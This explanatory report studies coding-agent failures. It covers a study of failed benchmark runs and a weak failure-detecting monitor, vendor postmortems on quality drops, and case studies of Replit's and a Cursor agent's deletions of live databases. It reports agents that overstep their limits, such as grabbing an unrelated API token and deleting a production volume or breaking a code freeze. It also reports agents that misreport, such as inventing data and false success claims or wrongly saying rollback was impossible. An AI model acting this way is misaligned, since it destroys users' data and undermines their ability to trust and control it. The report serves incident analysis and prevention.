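In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined individual runs to find the point of failure. They studied 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, using seven models and three harnesses in combination. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people then reviewed every failed run and settled the labels.

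The reviewers marked three points in each failed run: the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in the first third of the run, well before any visible sign of trouble.

Agents usually had little time to correct the decisive error, with a median gap of one step between it and the point of no return. (This is shorter than the difference between the two medians because some runs stayed recoverable for a long time.) The reviewers identified both points in hindsight, and the point of no return means only that the agent did not recover, though it may still have been able to.

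In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. At step 2, the command to enter that folder failed without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when Git reported that the current folder was not a repository. The mistake did little harm in a test environment, but a deletion command based on the same assumption could have destroyed the wrong files.

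Wrong assumptions of this kind were the most common cause of failure, at 30.7% of failed runs. In another 14.9%, the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement. Altogether, in 57.9% of failures the agent had the information it needed or could have checked it. Lack of knowledge or skill explained 32.8%, and most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, and a typical recovery took five steps. Visible warning signs appeared about as often in successful runs as in failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one of them 92% of the time in successful runs, compared with 37% in failed runs before the point of no return.

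Once a run was beyond recovery, the agent stopped promptly in only 18% of cases. In 26% of failed runs, it claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually once the run could no longer be recovered. False claims of completion also appear in reports of real incidents. The final message of a long and troubled run therefore needs an independent check.

Automatic supervision caught few of these failures early. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the agent had passed the point of no return. The model was right 82% of the time when it raised an alarm, but it detected only 18.2% of the lost runs. The detection rate rose to 28.8% when the researchers also supplied the task's main requirements. The model flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

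Most of the models in the study are from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors. But the delay between an error and its first visible sign also depends on the commands and the environment, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily remove that delay.

### The same model in different tools

In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or complete whole software projects from written requirements. They ran the same models in several commercial tools. Automatic tests made up 80% of each score, and a review of whether the code followed the requirements made up the rest.

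| Tool | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| Augment | 70.1 | 72.4 |
| Claude Code | 68.9 | 57.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 67.2 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 60.4 | 77.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1 in Augment and 60.4 in Codex. Sonnet and GPT-5 were only about two points apart in Augment, so changing the tool could matter more than changing the model. No tool was best for both models. OpenAI's Codex had the highest score of any tool with OpenAI's GPT-5 but the lowest with Anthropic's Sonnet.

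The benchmark has only 20 problems, and each pairing was run once on each problem, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. The runs Zhao and colleagues studied give firmer evidence because every pairing was tested on the same 89 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of them in one harness and 40% in another, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5's pass rate ranged from 34% to 45%, which is less conclusive.

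Even a small difference in the harness may affect the score. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt ten programming problems eight times each under two system prompts that differed only in the agent's name. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts was 98.8% with one name and 79.3% with the other. That gap amounts to about two of the ten problems, so the experiment needs repeating on a larger set.

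### Changes after the benchmark

Vendors keep changing their products after they publish a score. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company found no fault in the service that runs the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to give users faster answers. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the harness keep clearing it at every turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

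The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. On a test of 100 tasks, a drop of that size would mean about three more failures, which is easy to mistake for chance.

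Anthropic's checks had missed all three problems. According to InfoQ (2026), many employees weren't using the public version of the product, the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect the effect of the prompt change. InfoQ also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had shifted from examining the code first to editing it first. The symptoms she found match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm every detail of her analysis.

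Faults can also arise in the service that runs the model. In August 2025, some requests to Claude went to servers set up for a different length of prompt. InfoQ (2025) reports that this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that later requests from the same user were likely to reach the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. A separate configuration error occasionally made the models produce words that didn't fit the context.

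OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes several smaller ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. Performance also fell each time the harness replaced a long conversation with a summary. A fault in how the system selected words affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

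One of the problems was that the model sometimes responded to a failed edit by deleting the file and trying to create it again. If the user interrupted the agent between the two steps, or the second step failed, the file would be lost.

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the internal evidence. The accounts are more credible because the companies admit to faults that their own tests missed. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, prompt, tools or permission rules calls for new tests of the parts it affects. Customers can't do this when a vendor makes a change without telling them. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and have more of its staff use the public version. It says users' reports and reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults.

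## Replit, July 2025: a database deleted during a code freeze

Benchmarks run agents on disposable copies of a project, so mistakes there don't destroy anyone's data. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app it was helping Jason Lemkin build, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data about a day later, after the agent had wrongly told him that this was impossible.

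Replit lets people build and publish software from a web browser. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding, and the agent writes the code and sets up the database. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for people who start software businesses. He posted about the project almost every day, and most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from those posts.

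### Nine days of building

Lemkin's first account, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, dates from 12 July. He had built a prototype in a few hours and was delighted with it, but he doubted that vibe coding could yet produce software good enough to sell. The app that later went wrong was a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts. Lemkin built it entirely on Replit and stored the data there too, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

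By the seventh day he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had been charged $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan.

The trouble started on the eighth day, which TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates to 17 July. Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a test result. He also said it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. He had the agent write an apology email and found half-truths in that too, but he kept working with it.

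Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, often just before a launch. He wrote it as a line in a directive file, a text file of standing instructions for the agent. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* gives the wording as "No more changes without explicit permission." Another rule required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about these warnings straight after mentioning the fictional people, so some of the warnings may have concerned invented data.

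On Friday 18 July, the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

### The agent's explanation and the rollback

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, and it answered that it had. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin then asked it to rate the damage, it gave a score of 95 out of 100.

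Many news reports treated these messages as a confession, but they are weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its prompt, and Lemkin's question already contained the accusation. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using it for nine days. (He may have collected the contacts earlier.)

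In the screenshots, the agent wrote that it had seen an empty database and assumed that a "push" would be safe, which suggests how the deletion happened. A push usually applies a new table layout to a database. This is harmless if the database is empty, but it can delete tables and their contents if it isn't. If this account is right, the agent acted on a wrong assumption it could have checked, which was also the most common cause of failure in the runs Zhao and colleagues studied. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't replay the session, although researchers later built a laboratory version of it.

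The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. According to Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes. Neon, whose database technology Replit used, says the same feature restores code and data together.

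Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, and much of the press called it a cover-up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a simpler explanation, that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. If so, it gave a confident answer about a function it had no information on. The invented data from the day before is harder to explain this way and looks more like the false claims of success that Zhao and colleagues found in some failed runs.

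Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. SaaStr calls the recovery successful, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records "significant data loss", and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also describes the case as real data loss. Someone who read only those last two summaries could conclude that the data was never recovered.

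### A rule in a prompt and a limit in the system

The agent could reach live data because Replit gave each app a single database. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, development and the published app used to share that database, so a change made during development could affect live users. Lemkin's agent had only one database to act on, unlike an agent that confuses staging with production and picks the wrong one of two. Customers could set up a second database with an outside provider, but they first had to know that they needed one, and SaaStr writes that it never imagined development and production shared a database.

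Because there was a single database, the freeze was the live records' only protection, and it was just a text instruction. When the model requested a database command, the harness ran it with credentials that allowed deletion, and the database could not check whether the user had asked the agent to stop.

Repeating a rule in capital letters may help, but even rare lapses add up over a long project. If a model obeys a written rule 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 independent opportunities to break it, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. SaaStr estimates that the project took more than 100 hours, enough time for many actions.

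A limit that the system enforces works even if the agent ignores an instruction, misunderstands the task, or loses the instruction when its history is shortened. If the agent's database account can only read, a command such as `DELETE FROM executives` returns an error and deletes nothing. The drawback is that the agent can't make legitimate repairs to live data either, so a person has to make them or grant the agent access for that purpose.

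On 20 July, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it on his first request of the day. He concluded that users had no way to enforce a code freeze in Replit or similar products.

### What Replit promised and what it shipped

Masad responded in a public post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and added, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He promised to refund Lemkin and investigate what had happened. He also announced several product changes, and Replit shipped the main ones.

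The most important change was the separation of databases, which Tessl reports arrived on the Monday, a day after Masad's post. It began as a beta for new apps only, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of Replit's announcement. According to its release notes of 5 December, Replit (2025) made a new database service the default for all new apps. This service creates a separate production database when the user publishes an app that has data. Some older apps copied from other apps kept sharing a database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion.

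Replit's agent can now look at production data only through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. This enforced limit would have stopped a direct deletion like the one in July 2025. It covers the production database that Replit manages, but an app may use another database that the customer has connected.

The agent's changes can still reach production indirectly. If it removes a table from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the live database when the user next publishes. Before applying changes that could remove data, Replit flags them and waits for the user's approval. The user can also try them on a temporary copy of the production system. A user who approves without reading the warning could still lose live data.

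The release notes in Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announce that the agent can consult Replit's documentation, which makes another false statement about rollback less likely. They also describe a redesigned database screen that makes it easier to tell development from production. One-click restore, which Masad mentioned in the same post, was largely in place already. In May, Replit (2025) had released previews of saved checkpoints in a safety update.

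Replit added the planning mode in September, according to its *September 5, 2025* (2025). The mode lets the user discuss ideas and draw up a list of tasks without the agent changing any code. Lemkin could have used it to keep asking questions during his freeze. SaaStr had objected before the release that such a mode would not truly enforce a freeze. In practice, the code does stay frozen for as long as the user remains in planning mode. Once the user switches back to building, the agent can again change things the user has told it to leave alone.

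### Who could have prevented it

Replit was both the tool vendor and, from the customer's point of view, the infrastructure provider. It wrote the harness, supplied the hosting and decided that each app would have one database. It bought some components from other companies. The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Neon hosted the database. Neither Anthropic nor Neon chose to give an agent working in development full access to live records.

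Replit is mainly responsible under Jarmak's principle that responsibility lies with those who have the practical power to prevent or reverse the damage. The company knew that development and production shared a database, and the speed of its first fix suggests that separating them was feasible. The AI Incident Database also lists Replit as both developer and deployer of the system, although Lemkin set the agent to work.

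Anthropic's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. A model that follows clear instructions more reliably might have left the database alone, and training is the model provider's job. But without the full prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's prompt when it requested the command. The agent later referred to the freeze, but Lemkin had just mentioned it, so those references don't show whether the instruction was there earlier.

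The Stack puts much of the blame on Lemkin. It describes the app as a quickly made pet project that hardly counted as "production", and suggests that he had not read the manual. His own posts partly support this. He had doubted from the start that the method was ready for commercial software, and by 17 July he had caught the agent inventing data and misreporting a test. He still kept working with live records, and then believed the agent when it reported that they were lost. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

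This criticism is fair when applied to the recovery. Lemkin could have checked the rollback function himself, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. A separate copy of the contacts would also have made the deletion much less serious.

The criticism applies less to the deletion itself. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the example of an operations manager with no coding skills who had built software that saved his company $145,000. Professional developers expect to keep test data and live data apart, but customers like that manager may not know to do this. They depend on the vendor's defaults, and in July 2025 Replit's default was to keep both in the same database. Even Lemkin, who had spent years around software companies, did not realise this until after the deletion.

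Lemkin welcomed Masad's changes as "Mega improvements" and went on using Replit. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* describes three products that SaaStr later released, all built by vibe coding. For one of them, a calculator that values start-ups, Lemkin did the analysis and tested the calculations elsewhere, then used Replit only to build the interface.

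## PocketOS, April 2026: one deletion and four companies

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. PocketOS used an agent from Cursor, a model from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) and servers from Railway, which recovered the data about two days later. Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented or reduced the loss. In Lemkin's case, Replit had supplied both the agent and the hosting, so it could fix most of the problem itself.

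### From a login problem to a deleted volume

Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning a key or password was not the one a service expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, or virtual disk.

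The agent needed an API token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services, through Railway's command-line tool. But the token also worked for everything else in the account.

The agent used `curl`, a common program for sending requests over the internet, to send a single request to Railway's API with the token. The request contained the instruction `volumeDelete` and the ID of one volume. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

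The volume held production data. Deleting any volume would have been an overeager action, because the task didn't call for it and PocketOS had created the token for another purpose. The agent later wrote that it had meant to delete a staging volume. If so, deleting this one was also a wrong-target error. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how the agent came to use the production volume's ID.

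The agent told the hosting company to remove the whole disk, so it never had to log in to the database. A read-only database account, which would have protected Lemkin's contacts, would not have helped here. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment on what determines the damage from such mistakes, runs its agent without a shell for a related reason. An agent with a shell may get around the safeguard under test.

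### Two days without the data

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Crane quotes him as replying, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." (Evals are automated tests of an AI system's behaviour.) The backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The company resumed operating with that copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

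When Crane published his post, he had been waiting roughly 30 hours for a firm answer from Railway, and PocketOS was running again without three months of records. Many reports took the figure from his post and described 30 hours of chaos or a 30-hour outage. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his post with Monday's date, probably because of a time zone difference.

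Cooper told ABC that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane also said that Cooper acted as soon as he found out. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, in which Crane quotes a reply from Cooper and then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. The repair seems to have been quick, and most of the two days apparently passed before the request reached someone who could carry it out. A published recovery procedure, one of Crane's demands, might have spared PocketOS much of the weekend delay.

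### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway published its explanation the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab, a developer relations engineer.

| Issue | Crane's account | Railway's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Every token has full powers, and Railway gives no warning when a user creates one | Narrower tokens existed, but the process led users to the broadest |
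| Deletion | One API request deletes a volume, with no confirmation | The dashboard delayed deletion by 48 hours, but the API did not |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they were lost with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |
| Recovery | Railway had no definite answer after more than 30 hours | Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of contact with Crane |

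The two accounts agree on the command and the lack of any delay. They disagree about tokens, and each is partly right. Crane was wrong that tokens can't be limited by environment, since Railway's project tokens can be. But those limits control which part of an account a token can reach, so they don't address Crane's other complaint, that a token made for managing domains could delete a database.

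Crane discussed the incident as jeremyccrane in the thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A commenter there checked Railway's documentation and found no way to restrict an API token to particular actions, so a narrower token might not have saved the database. A project token for staging could not have deleted the production volume. But if the domains belonged to the production system, PocketOS would have needed a production token to manage them, and that token could presumably have deleted the volume too.

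Cooper told ABC that the customer had "granted" its agent a token with full permissions. Abdelwahab, whose description is closer to Crane's, said that the agent found the token on the user's machine. PocketOS had carelessly left the token where the agent could read it, but had not given it to the agent for this task.

Cooper and Abdelwahab both call the API route a "legacy" endpoint, which suggests it was old and little used, but Abdelwahab also writes that the API had always worked this way and that customers' automated scripts relied on it. Another commenter in jeremyccrane's thread quoted Railway's documentation, which said a deleted volume would stay recoverable for 48 hours through a link sent by email. The quoted passage makes no exception for the API, so even a customer who had read it carefully could have expected a recovery period that API deletions did not have.

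Crane correctly quoted Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the request also deleted the records the dashboard uses to find the backups, so they looked unavailable. Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up its own. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for PocketOS, but reports that the customer got all its data back. Crane's statement that the backups were gone therefore turned out to be wrong, though it was reasonable given what he could see and read at the time.

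No public explanation from Cursor or Anthropic is known. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time of the recovery. ABC asked both for comment, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the magazine asked Anthropic, but neither article includes a reply.

Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. A commenter in the Hacker News thread says that Cursor asks by default before running an external command, but that users can choose "Always Allow". Crane doesn't say which setting PocketOS used or whether anyone approved the request, though Cursor could settle whether the prompt was on. If someone had switched it off, PocketOS had given up one of the protections Crane accuses Cursor of failing to provide.

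Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, the setting that is supposed to stop the agent from making changes.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had acted without being asked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented the reply as the agent "on the record", and most headlines called it a confession.

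The reply, like the explanation Lemkin received from Replit's agent, is text the model wrote after the event. The harness's only record of the model's reasons is whatever the model wrote while working. One commenter in jeremyccrane's thread pointed out that a different model or a person could read the same log and write an equally convincing explanation.

Some parts of the reply are still useful because outsiders could check them against the log. They could see whether the user had asked for a deletion, and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. But they could confirm that the agent had assumed the deletion would affect only staging only if the model had written something to that effect before sending the request.

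The apology would fit any of three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. An earlier command might have labelled the production volume as staging, in which case PocketOS or Railway should fix the label. The harness might have dropped an important instruction when it shortened the session, which Cursor should fix. Or the model might have had all the relevant information and ignored it, which would point to a problem with its training.

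The reply is also misleading about the rules. The system rule quoted in it begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", and the rule's examples are all Git operations, so the wording didn't cover the agent's deletion of a disk through a hosting company's API. The reply's justification for applying the rule is that the deletion was far worse than the examples, and Crane then treats the deletion as a breach of a general ban on destructive operations. A sensible person would extend the rule in the same way.

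Some commenters defended such explanations. One cited Anthropic's research suggesting that models have some limited access to their own internal states. Another replied with the same research's finding that "most of the time models fail to demonstrate introspection". A third brought up experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated invented reasons for actions they could not explain. Those experiments are a good reason to be careful with human testimony too, but they don't make the agent's account more reliable.

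Futurism noted that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. Crane wrote that the agent deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch, and the agent's reply also puts that word in quotation marks. He may have worked out this motive from the log or taken it from the reply. Railway independently confirms the command, the token and the volume, but has no independent evidence of why the agent acted.

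Crane published the command and the reply but not the full session log, which would be better evidence, especially any reasoning the model wrote before the request. Researchers could also restart the session many times from just before the deletion, changing one thing at a time. If the agent stopped deleting the volume once the labels were clearer, that would be stronger evidence of the cause than any apology.

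### One change for each company

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company could have applied the same delay to the API, as it did within days of the incident. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had nearly two days to undo the deletion. The service might still have gone down briefly, but PocketOS would not have had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. Of the four changes, this one had the best chance of preventing the loss because it didn't depend on the model or on how the customer had set up the agent.

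A company that closed on that Friday afternoon and checked again on Monday morning would have missed the 48-hour delay, unless someone saw the email. The delay also doesn't cover deletion commands inside the database.

Crane's first demand was for a confirmation step, but several programmers on Hacker News objected that an API has no person to ask. If the confirmation were another field in the request, the agent would fill it in. Amazon Web Services offers a stronger safeguard for some resources, called deletion protection, which must be switched off with a separate request before the resource can be deleted. An agent whose token has full permissions could send that request too. Crane therefore asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. That would have worked, but it would also have broken the scripts that customers use to delete test systems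 automatically.

The most useful change PocketOS could have made was to keep a daily copy of its database with another provider. It could then have restored Thursday's or Friday's data itself, even if Railway had kept no disaster backups, and lost at most about a day of bookings. PocketOS would have had to keep the copy's credentials away from the agent and occasionally check that it could restore the data. Railway's guide to Postgres backups recommends such exports as the layer that customers "control end to end" and can test cheaply.

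Removing the token from the file would have stopped this request, and PocketOS should have done that as well. But an agent that searches for credentials may find others. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a feature that connects agents to Railway through the developer's existing command-line login, so there may be a working login on a machine even when no project file contains a token. A separate backup protects the data whichever credential the agent finds.

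Cursor could have required the user's approval before running any command that deletes something on an outside service. The word `volumeDelete` appeared in the command itself, so even a simple filter could have caught it. Such a filter would miss the same request inside a script the agent had written earlier, and a user tired of prompts might approve the command without reading it. The change would have had a good chance of preventing this deletion, but Railway's delay offers better general protection.

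A sandbox could also keep credentials away from the agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes how Anthropic contains its own agents. If a credential never enters the sandbox, the agent can't take it, whether the attempt originates with the user, an attacker or the model itself. An ordinary sandbox might not have protected PocketOS, however. Crane says only that the token was in an unrelated file. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how insurers could reconstruct losses involving AI, says the agent found it by searching the code base. If so, a sandbox that gave the agent access to the whole project would have included the token. Cursor would also have had to hide secrets within the project, or block the connection to Railway.

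Anthropic could have trained the model more firmly not to use credentials that the user had not provided for the task. A model that behaved this way would have reported the mismatch and stopped. But training only changes how often a model does something, so nobody can say that firmer training would have prevented this deletion.

Later results suggest that Anthropic had room to improve. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of the newer Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models took destructive actions in Claude Code when testers had already written the opening of the model's output: 40–48% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview. In another test, with a simulated production system, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. These tests deliberately create dangerous situations, so the rates don't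 apply to everyday use, but they show that the tendency varies greatly between models and that a developer can reduce it.

### The model or its integration

Crane's post treats the deletion as a failure by Cursor and Railway. He left open how much of the blame belonged to the model and how much to its integration, meaning the tools, credentials and services around it. He promised to write about this separately.

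The model did contribute. As far as the public accounts show, nothing in the harness or Railway's API required it to search for a token or delete a volume. Anthropic knew before the incident that Opus 4.6 had a tendency of this kind. In the system card, the report published with the model, it noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", but judged that neither this nor other increases in misaligned behaviour were serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

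NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a more specific warning from Anthropic about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. The American Bazaar reports that in one case the model used a GitHub access token that was not its own. The agent at PocketOS used a Railway token in much the same way. Anthropic's own tests had shown the behaviour that led to this deletion, although the company could not have predicted the deletion itself.

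Crane argues that nobody can tell him he should have used a better model, because he was already paying for the best one on sale. This is a fair reply to a vendor that recommends an upgrade. But capability is a poor guide to operational safety, because Opus 4.6 was more capable than its predecessor and, according to Anthropic, more likely to overstep in some settings.

The size of the damage was due to the integration. Any script or tired engineer with the same token and the wrong volume ID would have deleted the same data. One commenter in jeremyccrane's thread admitted doing something very similar as a junior engineer, with a command that replaced a resource instead of updating it. If Railway had delayed the deletion, the model's behaviour would have caused only a minor incident.

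The model's training mainly affects how often an agent attempts a deletion like this, and the integration mainly affects how much is lost when it does. If a better-trained model made half as many attempts, some of the thousands of customers would still lose their databases, and they would lose as much as before. Delaying deletions or keeping a separate backup makes every such deletion recoverable, as long as somebody notices in time.

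The integration therefore deserves more of the blame for the data loss. Under Jarmak's principle that responsibility follows practical control, Railway is the most responsible. It knew its API lacked the dashboard's delay, and it could protect all its customers with one change. PocketOS comes next, because it chose where to keep the token and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says little about either decision in his post, and many programmers who read it criticised him for this. Cursor's share depends on the permission settings, which remain unknown. Anthropic is responsible for the model's tendency to overstep, but it had no control over the token, the deletion endpoint or the backups.

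Public records of the incident divide the blame differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as developers of the system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. Railway's API appears only among the systems involved, and an automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. This may reflect the database's focus on AI systems and their makers rather than hosting companies. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* identifies two gaps in control: the agent could reach a powerful token, and one request could remove the data and its backups together. The second point relies on Crane's account, so it needs to be corrected to reflect that the data survived.

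### What Railway changed, and what it left

Railway's API now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume, and it also delays deleting the backups. A reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread that the customer sungkhum started on Railway's forum, confirms that the API now has the same grace period as the dashboard. Abdelwahab promised only that Railway would review how it explains the different levels of token access. That would help customers choose a narrower token, but it would not create one limited to managing domains.

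Customers still lack protection against wiping a volume, which erases its contents but keeps the volume itself. In May 2026, less than two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, a customer who had replaced a production volume asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). According to the reply, the 48-hour period applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if the customer had wiped it. Another customer had asked for protection against volume wipes well before the PocketOS incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny). In August 2026, Railway's guide still included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

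Railway also wants agents to stop using raw tokens and recommends its MCP server instead, a service that offers agents a fixed set of tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the credentials expire quickly. The server limits only what an agent does through it. The agent at PocketOS used `curl` and a token from a file, and an agent with both could still act outside the server. Abdelwahab's conclusion that the MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

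Railway's own agent may also cause data loss. Abdelwahab says that it holds every destructive operation for the user to review. In the Hacker News thread, however, one customer said they asked the agent to enlarge a database volume, were told the change was "staged and ready to deploy", and then found the data gone and the volume moving from Europe to the United States. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but such reviews do have a weakness, because a user who sees a change described as a resize has no reason to expect a deletion.

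In September, Railway made it easier for users to recover data and isolate agents. Its command-line tool can now restore a Postgres database to an earlier point in time in a separate service, leaving the original intact. The tool also manages backup schedules, so customers should be careful about which agents may use it. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced the general release of isolated machines for coding agents. Customers can connect these machines to their private networks and existing databases, but an agent's isolation on a connected machine depends on its credentials.

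Railway tokens from April no longer work, for a reason unrelated to the deletion. On 21 October 2026, Railway disclosed that an intruder might have accessed customers' stored passwords and keys. It then invalidated all API and project tokens created before the breach, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026), written for the database company Prisma. Until then, a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS could have stayed valid for months.

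Crane wrote in his first post that he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit has become public. Any claim would face the liability caps in the companies' contracts and the limits of product liability law, and the recovery of the data removed much of the loss he could have claimed for. His tone towards Railway also changed once the data was back. He wrote that he had always loved its tools and wanted to help improve them, and he told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

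## Four further incidents: wrong targets and a disputed cause

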